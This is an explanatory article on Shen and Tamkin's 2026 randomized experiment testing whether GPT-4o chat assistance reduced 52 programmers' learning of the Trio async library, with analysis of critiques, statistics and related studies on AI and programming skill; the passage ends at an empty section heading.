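# Anthropic's randomized study of AI coding assistance and skill formation

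## What did the study ask, and how was it run?

AI coding assistants write, explain and correct code in response to requests in ordinary language. Software developers adopted them quickly after late 2022, and much of the early research measured how many tasks developers finished and how fast, with less attention to what they knew afterwards. Programmers normally learn an unfamiliar tool by using it at work, but with an assistant they may finish the job without learning the tool. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomized experiment with 52 programmers that tested whether AI help on an unfamiliar task keeps workers from gaining the skill the task would have taught.

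Judy Hanwen Shen did the work in the Fellows Program at the AI company Anthropic, where Alex Tamkin is on the staff. Shen and Tamkin released *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* on 28 January 2026, and a second version on 1 February corrected typing errors in the table of participants' backgrounds. Anthropic published a summary for general readers, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills*, on 29 January. The machine-learning conference ICLR also lists the paper for 2026. The main finding, that people who had AI help scored lower on a test of what they had just been working on, is unfavourable to Anthropic's own products, which include coding assistants.

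In several of the productivity trials that Shen and Tamkin review, less experienced workers gained the most speed from AI. This raised a concern because the same workers should be learning skills on the job, including those they would later need to check an AI's code. Shen and Tamkin therefore asked whether AI makes people faster at a task that requires new knowledge, and whether it changes how much of that knowledge they keep. They expected AI to make people faster, but hypothesized that people who generate code with it skip the stage at which they learn.

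The closest earlier evidence came from management consultants. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues described a trial at Boston Consulting Group with 573 consultants, most of whom had no coding experience. One group received ChatGPT and training in its use, while the other received training in Google, the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and similar resources. Each person then attempted two of three data-science tasks, with 90 minutes for each. Measured against the work of professional data scientists, the ChatGPT group did better by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction. Wiles and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that the two groups did equally well on five technical questions they answered afterwards without ChatGPT.

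The consultants with ChatGPT knew no more or less than the others at the end, but the test had only five questions and could have missed a difference. Consultants who will never work as data scientists also have little reason to retain the material. Shen and Tamkin extended the research to technical professionals learning something in their own trade, and asked whether using AI could leave them worse off than working without it.

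### Trio and the two tasks

Participants had to learn Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for asynchronous programming, which means writing a program that keeps several jobs going at once instead of finishing one before it starts the next. Programs spend a lot of time waiting for a web page to arrive or a file to load, and an asynchronous program uses that time to work on something else. Trio's *Tutorial* gives two typical examples, a program that fetches many web pages in parallel and a web server that handles many downloads at once. Only one piece of code runs at any instant, and Trio can switch between jobs only where the programmer has written "await".

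Trio manages such jobs with a "nursery". The programmer opens a nursery inside one function, called the parent, and starts other functions in it, called the children. The children run concurrently, and the parent cannot continue past the end of the nursery until they have all finished. If two children each sleep for one second, the whole program takes one second instead of two. If a child fails, Trio passes the error to the parent, whereas many other frameworks discard it.

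The most common beginner mistake is leaving out "await". The function then never runs, but Python carries on as if it had, without raising an error. The only clue is a warning that something called a coroutine "was never awaited", which can puzzle people for some time unless they have seen it before. Shen and Tamkin's quiz later included questions on this mistake and on how errors pass from child to parent.

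Before choosing Trio, Shen and Tamkin tried out tasks on other skills that junior engineers need, such as data analysis and plotting. Trio suited the study because recruits who had never used it were easy to find, since programmers ask far fewer questions about it on Stack Overflow than about asyncio, Python's standard library for the same purpose. Using Trio also requires concepts that people can be fluent in Python without knowing, but its developers designed it to be easy to use, so people can learn some of it in half an hour.

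Participants' first task was to write a timer that prints a line every second while other functions run, which requires a nursery and knowing how to start jobs in it. The second was to write a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. This requires error handling and, less obviously, a separate place to collect results, because a job started in a nursery doesn't return one. Both tasks came with a description, starter code, usage examples and a short explanation of the relevant Trio concepts, like a self-guided tutorial or the material a company gives new engineers.

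### From warm-up to quiz

Each session had four stages and lasted at most 75 minutes. All participants began with a ten-minute warm-up without AI, writing plain Python to draw a border around a list of strings. The warm-up let them get used to the website and gave the researchers a rough measure of their fluency.

Participants then had 35 minutes for the two Trio tasks, the only stage at which the groups differed. The 26 people in the AI group had a chat assistant in a panel beside their code, and the instructions encouraged them to use it. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. It had access to the participant's current code and could produce a complete, correct solution to both tasks on request. The 26 people in the control group did the same tasks in the same editor without the assistant. Both groups could search the web and had instructions to work as fast as they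 could.

Sean Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, wondered why an Anthropic-backed study would use GPT-4o when Anthropic had much better models of its own. The choice probably matters little for these two tasks, since GPT-4o could already solve both. The form of the assistant matters more, because a chat assistant only answers questions and participants still have to transfer the code and run it themselves, while a coding agent edits and runs the code for them.

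The third stage was a 25-minute quiz, which both groups took without AI. Its 14 questions were worth a total of 27 points and covered seven concepts used in the two tasks. Anthropic states that participants knew beforehand that there would be a quiz. The session ended with a five-minute survey.

Shen and Tamkin took four kinds of question from a review of how computer-science courses assess students: debugging (finding what is wrong with a piece of code), reading code, writing code, and concepts. They left out the writing questions partly because students would lose marks for syntax errors that a web search fixes in seconds. The omission also suited the purpose of the study. If AI increasingly writes the code, people most need the skills to check it, and remembering the exact form of a function call is one of the less important of these. The quiz score therefore does not show whether anyone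 could have written a Trio program alone afterwards.

Shen and Tamkin went through five versions of the quiz. They used item response theory, a set of statistical methods for judging test questions, to check that each question tracked the overall score and was neither too easy nor too hard. They also included the marking scheme in the preregistration, the public plan fixed before data collection, so they could not adjust the marking after seeing the answers.

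### The participants

Shen and Tamkin recruited participants through a crowd-work platform. To qualify, people had to have more than a year of Python experience, write Python at least weekly, have tried AI coding tools a few times and never have used Trio. The researchers wanted 50 people and sent the study to 58, of whom 53 finished all the parts. One of the 53 had not realised that the quiz ran over several pages, ran out of time and left four questions blank, so the researchers excluded this person under a preregistered rule, leaving 52. Each received a flat $150 for a session that took 58.5 minutes on average.

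The table of backgrounds in the first version contained errors. These are the main figures as Shen and Tamkin corrected them in version 2:

| | AI group (26) | Control group (26) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 years of coding experience | 2 | 2 |
| 4–6 years | 10 | 9 |
| 7 years or more | 14 | 15 |
| Had used asyncio before | 18 | 20 |
| 0–2 of 5 correct on a check of asynchronous programming | 5 | 5 |
| 3–4 of 5 correct | 18 | 15 |
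| 5 of 5 correct | 3 | 6 |
| Time on the warm-up | 6.5 min | 8 min |

The groups were well matched for their size. The control group had a few more people with a perfect score on the asynchronous check, which could have helped it on the quiz, but it was also slower in the warm-up. Differences of three people can be expected by chance in groups of 26.

The table shows that 29 of the 52 participants had been coding for seven years or longer and only four for three years or less, which fits less well with Anthropic's description of them as "mostly junior" software engineers. The description may be defensible in terms of job titles, since a 28-year-old who started coding at school could have ten years of coding experience but only two of employment. But it is misleading as a guide to what the experiment tested. The participants were competent programmers, most of whom had already done asynchronous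 work with another library, and they were novices only at Trio. The study therefore provides little direct evidence about beginners who learn to program with AI from the start.

The participants also had little reason to care about Trio. They earned the same however much they learned, and none of them needed the library the next day. Goedecke criticizes the study for this, and Shen and Tamkin list it as a limitation. An engineer who expects to maintain the code for a year might stop to read what the assistant wrote.

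### What the pilots changed

Four pilot studies came first, and the final design is largely a record of what went wrong in them.

Participants cheated in the first two pilots, which ran on the original crowd-work platform. In pilot A (39 participants), 35% of the control group used AI anyway, pasting the instructions into a chatbot and the answers back into the editor. Shen and Tamkin gave sterner warnings in pilot B (107 participants), but about a quarter of the control group still used AI. People also used it on the quiz. The cheating made the control group close to useless because it obscured the difference the experiment was supposed to measure. The platform had no screen recording to detect it, so Shen and Tamkin moved to one that did. In the recordings from the two pilots there, they saw no control participant using AI and nobody using it on the quiz.

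The recordings showed a different problem in pilot C, which had 20 participants. People scrolled back and forth through the quiz because the code in one question gave away the answer to another, so Shen and Tamkin split the quiz across separate pages. They also cut the coding tasks from five to two. With five, the AI group finished more tasks in the time allowed and so encountered more of the concepts on the quiz, which gave them an advantage unrelated to how well they learned from each task.

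Pilot D, again with 20 people, was close to the final design of the study. Only 60% of the controls finished both tasks in 35 minutes, compared with 90% of the AI group. The recordings showed that this was because several controls got stuck on ordinary Python unrelated to Trio, such as formatting a string or writing a "try/except" block, which catches errors. For the main study, Shen and Tamkin added hints on both points to the instructions.

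Shen and Tamkin also used pilot D to plan the main study. Researchers often express a difference between groups as Cohen's d, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.8 counts as large. The AI group was faster by d = 1.11 and scored lower on the quiz by d = 1.7. Small pilots tend to produce inflated estimates, and this one had only 20 people. Shen and Tamkin halved the quiz effect and planned the main study around 0.85. An experiment with 25 people in each group has roughly a five in six chance of detecting an effect of that size, but a poor chance of detecting a much smaller one.

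### Tools against no tools?

About two weeks after publication, Jennifer Moore, who blogs as jenniferplusplus, argued in *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* that the experiment compared "tools vs no-tools" rather than AI with no AI. Participants worked under a time limit on a website built for job interviews, not in their normal work environment. Moore infers from the trouble in pilot D that the editor lacked code completion, which fills in function names and syntax as a programmer types. If so, only the AI group could get that help, by asking the chatbot. On this view, the control group had worse tools and more stress, so the study supports no conclusion about AI and learning in either direction.

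Much of the description is fair. The setting was artificial, and an assistant that writes whole functions also handles the syntax. But the control group had added hints on the two points that had held people up, and they could search the web. The researchers logged these searches when they annotated the recordings. In the main study, 22 of the 26 controls (about 85%) finished both tasks, up from 60% in the pilot. Everyone in the AI group finished the second task, so the controls were still at some disadvantage.

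The larger problem for Moore's argument is that the control group scored higher despite having worse equipment. If stress and missing tools had hurt anyone's learning, they should have hurt the controls', and four of them took a quiz that covered a task they had never completed. This handicap would make the measured gap in scores smaller than the true one. It can distort the comparison of working times much more easily, because time that controls spent hunting for a bracket counts as time saved by AI.

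Two parts of the objection still hold. First, people without code completion have to look up each Trio function and type it out, and may remember it better as a result. If so, a control group with a normal modern editor would have learned somewhat less, and the gap between the groups would have been smaller. Second, both groups had a time limit, which may have hurt learning more in the AI group because participants could use the AI to finish faster. One participant in that group told Shen and Tamkin that they had wanted to understand Trio better but held back because they knew there wouldn't be time.

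## Did AI help reduce learning, and did it save time?

People who had AI help learned less, as far as the quiz could measure. Shen and Tamkin report that the AI group averaged 4.15 points lower than the control group on the 27-point quiz (Cohen's d = 0.738). If the assistant had no effect on learning, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about one experiment in a hundred (p = 0.010), which is below the conventional one-in-twenty threshold for statistical significance.

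There is little evidence that the AI group were weaker programmers to begin with. They finished the warm-up faster, and the result barely changed when Shen and Tamkin adjusted for warm-up time (d = 0.725, p = 0.016). The control group also scored higher on average at every level of coding experience and rated their own learning higher in the final survey.

The two groups' scores still overlapped a good deal. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.74 means a randomly picked control participant would outscore a randomly picked AI user about 70% of the time.

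### The "17%" figure

Anthropic wrote that the AI group "scored 17% lower", which is the figure most people have seen. The AI group averaged 50% against 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points. In relative terms, its average was about a quarter lower, so anyone who reads "17% lower" as a relative difference will underestimate the gap.

The published figures are also inconsistent. In the paper, Shen and Tamkin convert a gap of 4.15 points out of 27 to 17%, but it is 15.4%. A 17% gap would be about 4.6 points. The chart description in Anthropic's post gives averages of about 50% and 65%, which fits 15.4% better than the 50% and 67% in the post's text. Neither the paper nor the post explains the discrepancy, and it remains in the paper's second version.

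The difference in points is the safer number to cite. The paper's other description, "two grade points", also slightly overstates the difference. On the common American scale of ten percentage points to a letter, 15 points is a grade and a half.

### How precise is the result?

Shen and Tamkin show the uncertainty as error bars on a chart but don't report an interval for the difference. The following calculation of that interval uses their numbers but is not in the paper.

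Dividing 4.15 by 0.738 gives the typical spread of individual scores, about 5.6 points. With 26 people in each group, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how much it would vary across repeats of the experiment) is 5.6 × √(1/26 + 1/26), or about 1.6 points. A 95% interval extends two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 1 point to about 7. Within that range, the AI group's loss goes from 4% of the quiz's points, which few people would notice, to more than a quarter of them.

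The true gap is more likely to be below 4.15 points than above it, even though the interval around that estimate is symmetrical. With this sample size and spread in scores, only an observed gap of at least 3.1 points could have reached statistical significance, so the estimate may be inflated, as the last pilot's was. But that pilot found a gap in the same direction, which makes it less likely that the result is due to chance alone.

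Moore found a difference of 17% hard to believe because he had seen nothing that large in the wider world. The interval includes much smaller differences. Moore read the error bars as running from about 40% to 59% for the AI group and from 59% to 72% for the controls, which implies that scores varied more among the people who had the assistant.

### Debugging, reading and concepts

Shen and Tamkin also split the scores by type of question. The control group did better on all three types, with the largest gap in debugging and the smallest in code reading. Shen and Tamkin find this unsurprising, since both groups had code to read but the control group ran into more errors and had to fix them.

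This analysis was exploratory and provides only weak evidence. There were fewer than five questions of each type on average, so one awkward question could change the order. Showing that AI harms debugging more than reading would require testing the difference between the two gaps, and Shen and Tamkin report no such test. They nevertheless write in the abstract that AI use "impairs conceptual understanding, code reading, and debugging abilities", although the experiment confirmed only a lower total score, not a separate effect on each skill. In its post, Anthropic singles out debugging as a possible area of particular concern, which is a reasonable hypothesis for the next experiment.

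### Was the AI group faster?

According to the chart in Anthropic's post, the AI group spent an average of about 23 minutes on the two Trio tasks and the control group about 25. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about two experiments out of five (p = 0.391). Shen and Tamkin had expected a clear speed-up but didn't find one.

AI could have saved a substantial amount of time or caused a small loss. The rounded averages and the p-value imply a standard error of about 2.3 minutes, and so a 95% interval from roughly 3 minutes slower to 7 minutes faster with AI. Saving 7 minutes out of 25 would cut working time by more than a quarter, which employers would want.

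The comparison probably understates the saving as well. The four controls who didn't finish can't count for more than 35 minutes each, however long they would have needed. If each of them had needed another ten, the control average would rise by about a minute and a half. (Four unfinished against none in the AI group is weak evidence taken alone. Chance would produce a split that lopsided about one time in nine.)

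The AI group wasn't faster partly because talking to the assistant took time. In the screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin saw people spend up to 11 minutes in total on queries, and up to six on a single one. Some asked as many as 15 questions. Anthropic adds that the result need not conflict with its earlier observational research, in which AI cut the time for some tasks by 80%, because the people in that research already had the skills they needed.

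### The people who retyped the code

Goedecke explains the missing speed-up differently. He reads the paper as showing that half of the AI users spent most of their time retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it. He argues that the AI users were 25% faster when those people are excluded.

The paper counts nine people who pasted the assistant's code, nine who retyped it, four who did some of each and four who mostly wrote their own. The "half" therefore includes the four who mixed the two methods. Those who pasted finished fastest, and those who wrote their own code were also relatively quick. Those who retyped or mixed methods took about as long as the control group. These counts seem inconsistent with the paper's finding that only 16 of the 25 AI users with a recording ever asked the assistant to generate code. Assistants often include sample code in an explanation, so some of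 the others may have copied code they hadn't asked for.

Goedecke is right that nobody needs to retype code and that a coding agent removes the step. His 25% figure is much less certain. Random assignment made the two groups comparable, but participants then chose whether to paste or retype. Suppose the retypers work slowly and carefully at everything. The control group should contain about as many people like that, but they had no AI code to retype, so no one can identify and exclude them. Excluding slow workers from only the AI group would make AI look faster even if it saved no time.

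Shen and Tamkin also saw no notable difference in quiz scores between people who retyped the assistant's code and people who pasted it, though they print no exact scores for these subgroups. This counts a little against the idea that the controls remembered more simply because they had typed everything out, although copying a finished answer is a different exercise from looking up a function and working out where it goes. The four people who wrote their own code and used the assistant for clarification did well, and Goedecke puts them perhaps a point below the controls.

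### Could faster work make up for learning less?

Goedecke also argues that programmers who use AI might learn less from each task but finish more tasks. Even if they learn only 75% as much per task, their total learning could be the same or higher.

If AI users learn 75% as much per task, they need to complete 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33 tasks for every task done by hand to learn the same amount. They would therefore have to finish each task in three quarters of the time it takes by hand, which is the speed-up Goedecke calculated after leaving out the retypers. On his numbers, AI users would learn about as much per hour as people who code by hand.

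Based on the group averages, participants using AI would learn less than the others in the same amount of time, even if they used the time saved to do more tasks. If quiz scores measure learning, they learned 77% as much per task (50% against 65%), and taking 23 minutes rather than 25 would let them do 9% more tasks. Together, these figures imply 84% as much learning. This estimate is rough, since both inputs are uncertain and some people could have answered some questions without having learned anything about Trio.

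Shen and Tamkin's study couldn't have detected the benefit Goedecke has in mind, because it limited everyone to the same two tasks. That limit made sense for measuring how much people learn from a given task, but working programmers don't have it. The argument also assumes that the extra tasks teach something new and that many shallow lessons add up to a deep one. Goedecke himself suspects that there is "no substitute for painstakingly working through a codebase by hand", and suggests that engineers may one day have to spend about a fifth of their time studying their code.

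### Why speed has become hard to measure

Larger trials in normal working conditions should give better evidence on speed, but they have had problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studies experienced developers working on their own open-source projects (METR, 2026). The developers list the tasks they plan to do, and METR randomly decides for each one whether they may use AI. In the first half of 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer (interval 2% to 39%).

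METR began a second round in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who had also been in the first round now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR trusts neither estimate, mainly because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made this worse. Time spent was also hard to measure, since people who use coding agents often work on something else while the agent runs.

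The missing developers and tasks are the ones AI would be expected to help most, so METR thinks its figures probably understate the speed-up. One remedy it is considering is to assign everyone a fixed task, with or without AI, as Shen and Tamkin did. People will work without AI for an hour for $150, and they can't withhold a task that someone else chose. But Shen and Tamkin's speed result comes from two short exercises with a chat assistant from 2024, so it has little bearing on how much time a coding agent saves today.

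### Does the gap last?

Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks. Graham Lee, who writes about software engineering, objects in *Opinionated Read* that it therefore tested near-immediate recall, and that its relation to lasting knowledge or to skill "remains unexplored". He asks what would have happened if the quiz had come four hours, a day or a week later, and whether the scores would predict how well people did on a related task later. Anthropic concedes that the study doesn't answer questions about the longer term.

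Each group included only two of the least experienced programmers, so almost any difference in their quiz scores would fail to be significant. The scores therefore don't support Lee's further claim that AI saved these programmers a lot of time without significantly reducing what they learned.

There is now some evidence from a delayed test. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) gave computer-science undergraduates in Sydney three short problems in the programming language C. Of the 55 students in the analysis, 29 had ChatGPT and 26 had Google with its AI features switched off. The ChatGPT group's code scored 89%, compared with 69% for the Google group. Both groups then answered ten open questions about the tasks without help, and answered the same questions again 48 hours later.

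| Average recall score | ChatGPT | No AI |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the tasks | 41% | 53% |
| 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |

Both gaps (about 0.7 and 0.8 on a scale much like Cohen's d) are statistically significant and close in size to Shen and Tamkin's. Bergh and colleagues found no sign that either group forgot faster. The students with ChatGPT learned less during the session and were still behind by about the same amount two days later.

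That answers part of Lee's objection, since it shows that a gap on an immediate test can still be there the next day. But answering questions helps people remember the material, so the first test may have raised scores on the second. Several questions were also about details of the student's own solution, and one required students to recall a line of their code. Immediately afterwards, 85% of the students without AI could recall a line accurately, compared with 48% of those with ChatGPT. People who paste in an answer are likely to forget its wording but may still understand how it works.

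In the study by Bergh and colleagues, students without AI spent 24.1 minutes on the problems and students with AI spent 16.4, so the group without AI may have remembered more simply because they looked at the material for longer. The researchers chose not to adjust for this because the tool itself changed how long people worked, and an adjustment would have removed part of the effect they wanted to measure. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the groups' times differed by only about two minutes, so total time is a poor explanation for the gap in learning there.

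An older experiment had a different result. *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), by Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues, followed 69 children aged 10 to 17 who were learning Python over three weeks. About half of them had Codex, an early OpenAI code generator. During training, the Codex group scored 80% on the tasks where they could use it, compared with 44% for the other group, and took a little over half as long. All the children then took tests without AI, one a day after training and another a week later. According to Bergh and colleagues, Codex had no significant effect on either test.

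In some ways this is closer to what Lee asked for, because the children had to write new programs by hand a week later. A study of 69 people could easily miss a moderate difference, so it doesn't prove that the AI did no harm. The training also differed from that in the other two experiments. After each task on which they could use Codex, the children had to modify a working solution without it, and instructors gave them feedback whenever they submitted something wrong. The Codex group also completed more of the course's tasks than the other group (91% against 79%), so the children in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study could benefit from doing more tasks, a possibility that Shen and Tamkin's design had excluded.

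## Why did some people who used AI still learn?

Quiz scores varied widely within the AI group. To find out why, Shen and Tamkin studied how people had used the assistant. They watched the screen recordings of 51 of the 52 participants (one recording from the AI group was missing) and noted when each person typed to the assistant, received an answer, searched the web, pasted or retyped code, hit an error or finished a task. They also sorted the messages to the assistant by purpose. People asked for an explanation 79 times, for code 51 times and for help with debugging nine times. A few messages thanked the assistant or asked what it could do.

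Based on the type and number of these queries, how people spread them over the two tasks, and how long people spent actively coding, Shen and Tamkin described six interaction patterns:

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
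| Conceptual questions only | Asked about ideas, wrote the code and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Delegation | Asked only for code and used it as the answer | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly asked the AI to find faults or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

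The patterns cover 24 people. The missing recording accounts for one of the other two AI users, and the paper doesn't explain the second.

The 12 people in the upper three patterns averaged about 69% on the quiz ((2 × 86 + 3 × 68 + 7 × 65) ÷ 12), and the 12 in the lower three averaged 33%. So half of the AI users did about as well as the control group (65% or 67%). The higher-scoring half also finished slightly faster, in 23 minutes on average against about 25 for the control group.

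### Did better questions cause better learning?

Shen and Tamkin write in their abstract that three of the patterns "preserve learning outcomes", which sounds like advice. Anthropic is rightly more careful in its post, saying that the analysis "does not draw a causal link" between the patterns and learning. As with pasting and retyping, participants chose how to use the assistant. A programmer who already understands asynchronous code can ask one precise question and write the rest, while someone who is lost is more likely to ask for the whole function. Their scores would differ even if the assistant had taught neither of them anything. Curiosity could have the same effect, since curious people ask more questions and also read the instructions more closely.

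Shen and Tamkin also use prior experience to explain another result. Within each group, people who spent more time actively coding scored lower, and they attribute this to experienced programmers needing less time and knowing more at the start. They don't report checking whether experience also differed between the six patterns.

Comparing the better half of the AI group with the whole control group is also misleading, because the better half of the control group would have averaged about 80%. Individual scores had a typical spread of about 21 percentage points. By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, ranking the AI users by quiz score alone and splitting the list in the middle would give halves averaging about 67% and 33%. Grouping them by behaviour gave 69% and 33%. Behaviour therefore separated high and low scorers about as cleanly as the scores themselves would have, which is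 surprising for a 14-question quiz. Shen and Tamkin don't report hiding the scores from whoever did the sorting, and knowing them could have influenced the borderline cases.

The labels in the table are less clear-cut than they look. Of the 25 AI users with a recording, 21 asked for at least one explanation, and the other four asked only for code. So the people in the progressive-reliance and debugging patterns, who scored 35% and 24%, had asked for explanations too. The four "iterative debuggers" sent 5 to 15 queries each, or at least 20 in total, but only nine queries in the whole study counted as debugging. The highest score in the table, 86%, is the average of two people.

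### A student study with "near-identical results"

InfoQ's *Anthropic Study*, a news report for software developers, says independent research confirmed the patterns with "near-identical results". That research, *The Impact of Large Language Models on Programming Education and Student Learning Outcomes* (Jošt, Taneski and Karakatič, 2024), is a study of 32 second-year students in Slovenia. The students spent nine weeks learning React, a library for building web pages, and could use AI as they liked on four assignments. In the tenth week, they had two hours to build an application without AI. After receiving their grades, they rated how much they had used AI for code, debugging and explanations.

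Students who reported using AI more tended to have lower grades. The correlation between use and grades was −0.31 for generating code, −0.36 for debugging and −0.20 for explanations, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Only the first two were statistically significant, and Jošt and colleagues concluded that using AI for explanations "might not hinder, and could potentially aid" learning.

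Even the correlation for explanations is negative, so the data don't show a benefit. They also don't show that explanations are safer than generated code, because a sample of 32 is too small to distinguish −0.20 from −0.31. Jošt and colleagues tested only for harm, which halves the p-values. A two-sided test would give p = 0.09 for generating code, which is not significant. The correlations may also arise because weaker students used AI more, a possibility that Jošt and colleagues recommend investigating. The six patterns have the same selection problem, and this study can't resolve it.

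### Learning from one's own errors

Shen and Tamkin attribute the control group's higher scores to the errors its members had to fix. The median participant encountered three errors in the control group and one in the AI group. Twelve people finished both tasks without an error, and ten of them had the AI assistant.

Many of the errors were mistyped names, which teach nobody much about Trio. Others required some understanding of the library, and the control group met far more of these. One of them arises when a programmer passes `fetch()` to Trio instead of `fetch`:

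```python
async def fetch():
    await trio.sleep(1)
    print("record received")

async def main():
    async with trio.open_nursery() as nursery:
        nursery.start_soon(fetch())   # wrong: TypeError
        # nursery.start_soon(fetch)   # right
```

In Python, `fetch` is the function and `fetch()` is a call to it. Calling an ordinary function runs it, but calling an asynchronous function only creates a "coroutine object", a run of the function that hasn't started. Trio's `start_soon` needs the function itself because Trio calls it when the job starts. Passing a coroutine object instead stops the program with a TypeError.

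A programmer who works out why the parentheses have to go has learned that calling an asynchronous function doesn't run it. This also explains the missing-"await" mistake, since a line that says only `fetch()` creates a coroutine object that nothing ever runs. And because Trio makes the call, the result doesn't come back to the line that started the job, which is why the second task needed a separate place to collect results. All of this was on the quiz. Someone who pastes the error message into the chat can get a working line back without learning any of it. (So can someone who deletes the parentheses by trial and error.)

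The experiment provides good evidence that participants with AI made fewer errors because of it, since participants were randomly assigned to groups. Anthropic hypothesizes that having fewer errors lowered their scores, but the experiment doesn't show this. Participants with AI may also have read less. One of them told Shen and Tamkin that they "got lazy" and hadn't studied the introduction to Trio and its examples as closely as they otherwise would have. Reading less could produce the same gap in scores even if people learned nothing from their errors.

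Moore doubts the explanation that errors teach, because the iterative debuggers had the lowest scores. They spent the longest on the tasks and, Moore argues, met the most errors while going back and forth with the chatbot.

Shen and Tamkin's claim is about errors people resolve independently, so the objection would defeat only a theory that seeing errors is enough. The seven people who asked only conceptual questions also met many errors. They fixed these on their own and averaged 65%, while the debuggers had the assistant fix theirs and averaged 24%. The theory predicts this gap, but it could also arise if the people who understood Trio least got stuck most often and asked for help. Either explanation also fits the pattern across the AI group, where people who used a larger share of their queries for debugging scored lower (r = −0.41).

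### Making people explain the code

Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that assigns people a way of using AI. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) describes one with 78 novices, mostly students, who had up to 90 minutes to build a course-scheduling application in React. A third worked without AI and a third used it freely. The rest had the same AI but couldn't insert its code until they had explained how the code worked. A second AI model marked each explanation and asked guiding questions until the explanation was good enough, which took 2.4 attempts on average.

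Sankaranarayanan then switched off the AI and broke everyone's program by removing the "await" keywords from its database calls, along with the code that handled failed requests. Participants had 30 minutes to repair it:

| Condition while building | Repaired the program |
|---|---|
| No AI | 18 of 26 |
| Unrestricted AI | 6 of 26 |
| AI with required explanations | 16 of 26 |

The two AI groups had built about equally good applications. Because people were randomly assigned to explain the code or not, differences in ability probably didn't cause the gap between 6 and 16. Compared with the six patterns, this is much better evidence that the way people use AI affects what they learn.

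The test did favour the people who had to explain, though. They had to explain how the code handled "state updates", which is close to what later broke, and one of Sankaranarayanan's examples of an acceptable answer describes what "await" does. They also spent longer building the application (65 minutes against 48), so some of the benefit may come from extra time or from a hint about where to look. Still, they had to explain the AI's code rather than repair it, and they did nearly as well as those who had worked without AI. This suggests that fixing errors is only one way to learn how code works.

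### Do people give up sooner after using AI?

If people learn by working through difficulties, AI could also harm learning by making them less willing to try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. Participants solved problems with or without GPT-5 for around ten minutes. Those using GPT-5 then lost access to it without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. They could skip problems or answer incorrectly without penalty.

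In the first experiment, on fractions, the AI group solved 57% of the final problems and the control group solved 74%. But Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved too few of the practice problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that check by copying its answers. The second experiment corrected this with a test beforehand, and the gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% and the control group 77%. In the third, on reading comprehension, the AI group scored 76% and the control group 89%. The AI group skipped more problems in all three experiments, but in the second the difference (10% against 7%) could easily be due to chance. The evidence is therefore stronger for lower performance than for lower persistence, and both were measured immediately after the AI was removed.

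Liu and colleagues also asked the AI users in the second experiment what they had used it for:

| Group | People | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| Did not use it | 37 | 89% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% |

This resembles Shen and Tamkin's result, with the advantage that the groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand. But the people who ignored the AI worked in almost the same way as the control group and still scored 12 points higher, a difference as large as the one between the control group and the people who wanted answers. The AI can't be the reason, so they were probably better or more determined to begin with, in ways that the earlier test's three easy fractions didn't reveal. Liu and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't necessarily causal.

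### Years of practice instead of an hour

In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a website where programmers practise on set problems and compete for a rating. Yao distinguishes AI that replaces a learner's practice from AI that supports it, for example by giving hints. Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao infers it from signs that people are solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts per problem and making fewer quick retries after a failure. These signs also come close to measuring how rarely people work through their own errors.

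Yao examined two elite contests that ban AI. Most users had never reached the finals of either. Among them, those whose practice patterns were one standard deviation more AI-like gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, when the average gain was about 300. Among the elite contestants, there was no clear relationship. Among university finalists who had started competing since mid-2021, those whose practice had become more AI-like had team scores about 0.16 of a problem higher, on an average of 4.8. Yao suggests that the contests' qualifying rounds filter out people who let AI replace their practice and leave those who use it as support.

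Records like these cover years of ordinary practice by people who care about the outcome, which a one-hour experiment can't do. They can show that practising with few errors goes together with slower improvement for most users, but not that AI caused it, or even that these people used AI. Yao found that the change in practice habits didn't start at ChatGPT's release and was largest on problems that AI handles worst, so something else may account for much of it. The result for university finalists is based on only 67 people. Yao treats the difference between elite and other users as suggestive, partly because many users stopped practising during the period and dropped out of the comparison.

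### When AI improved learning

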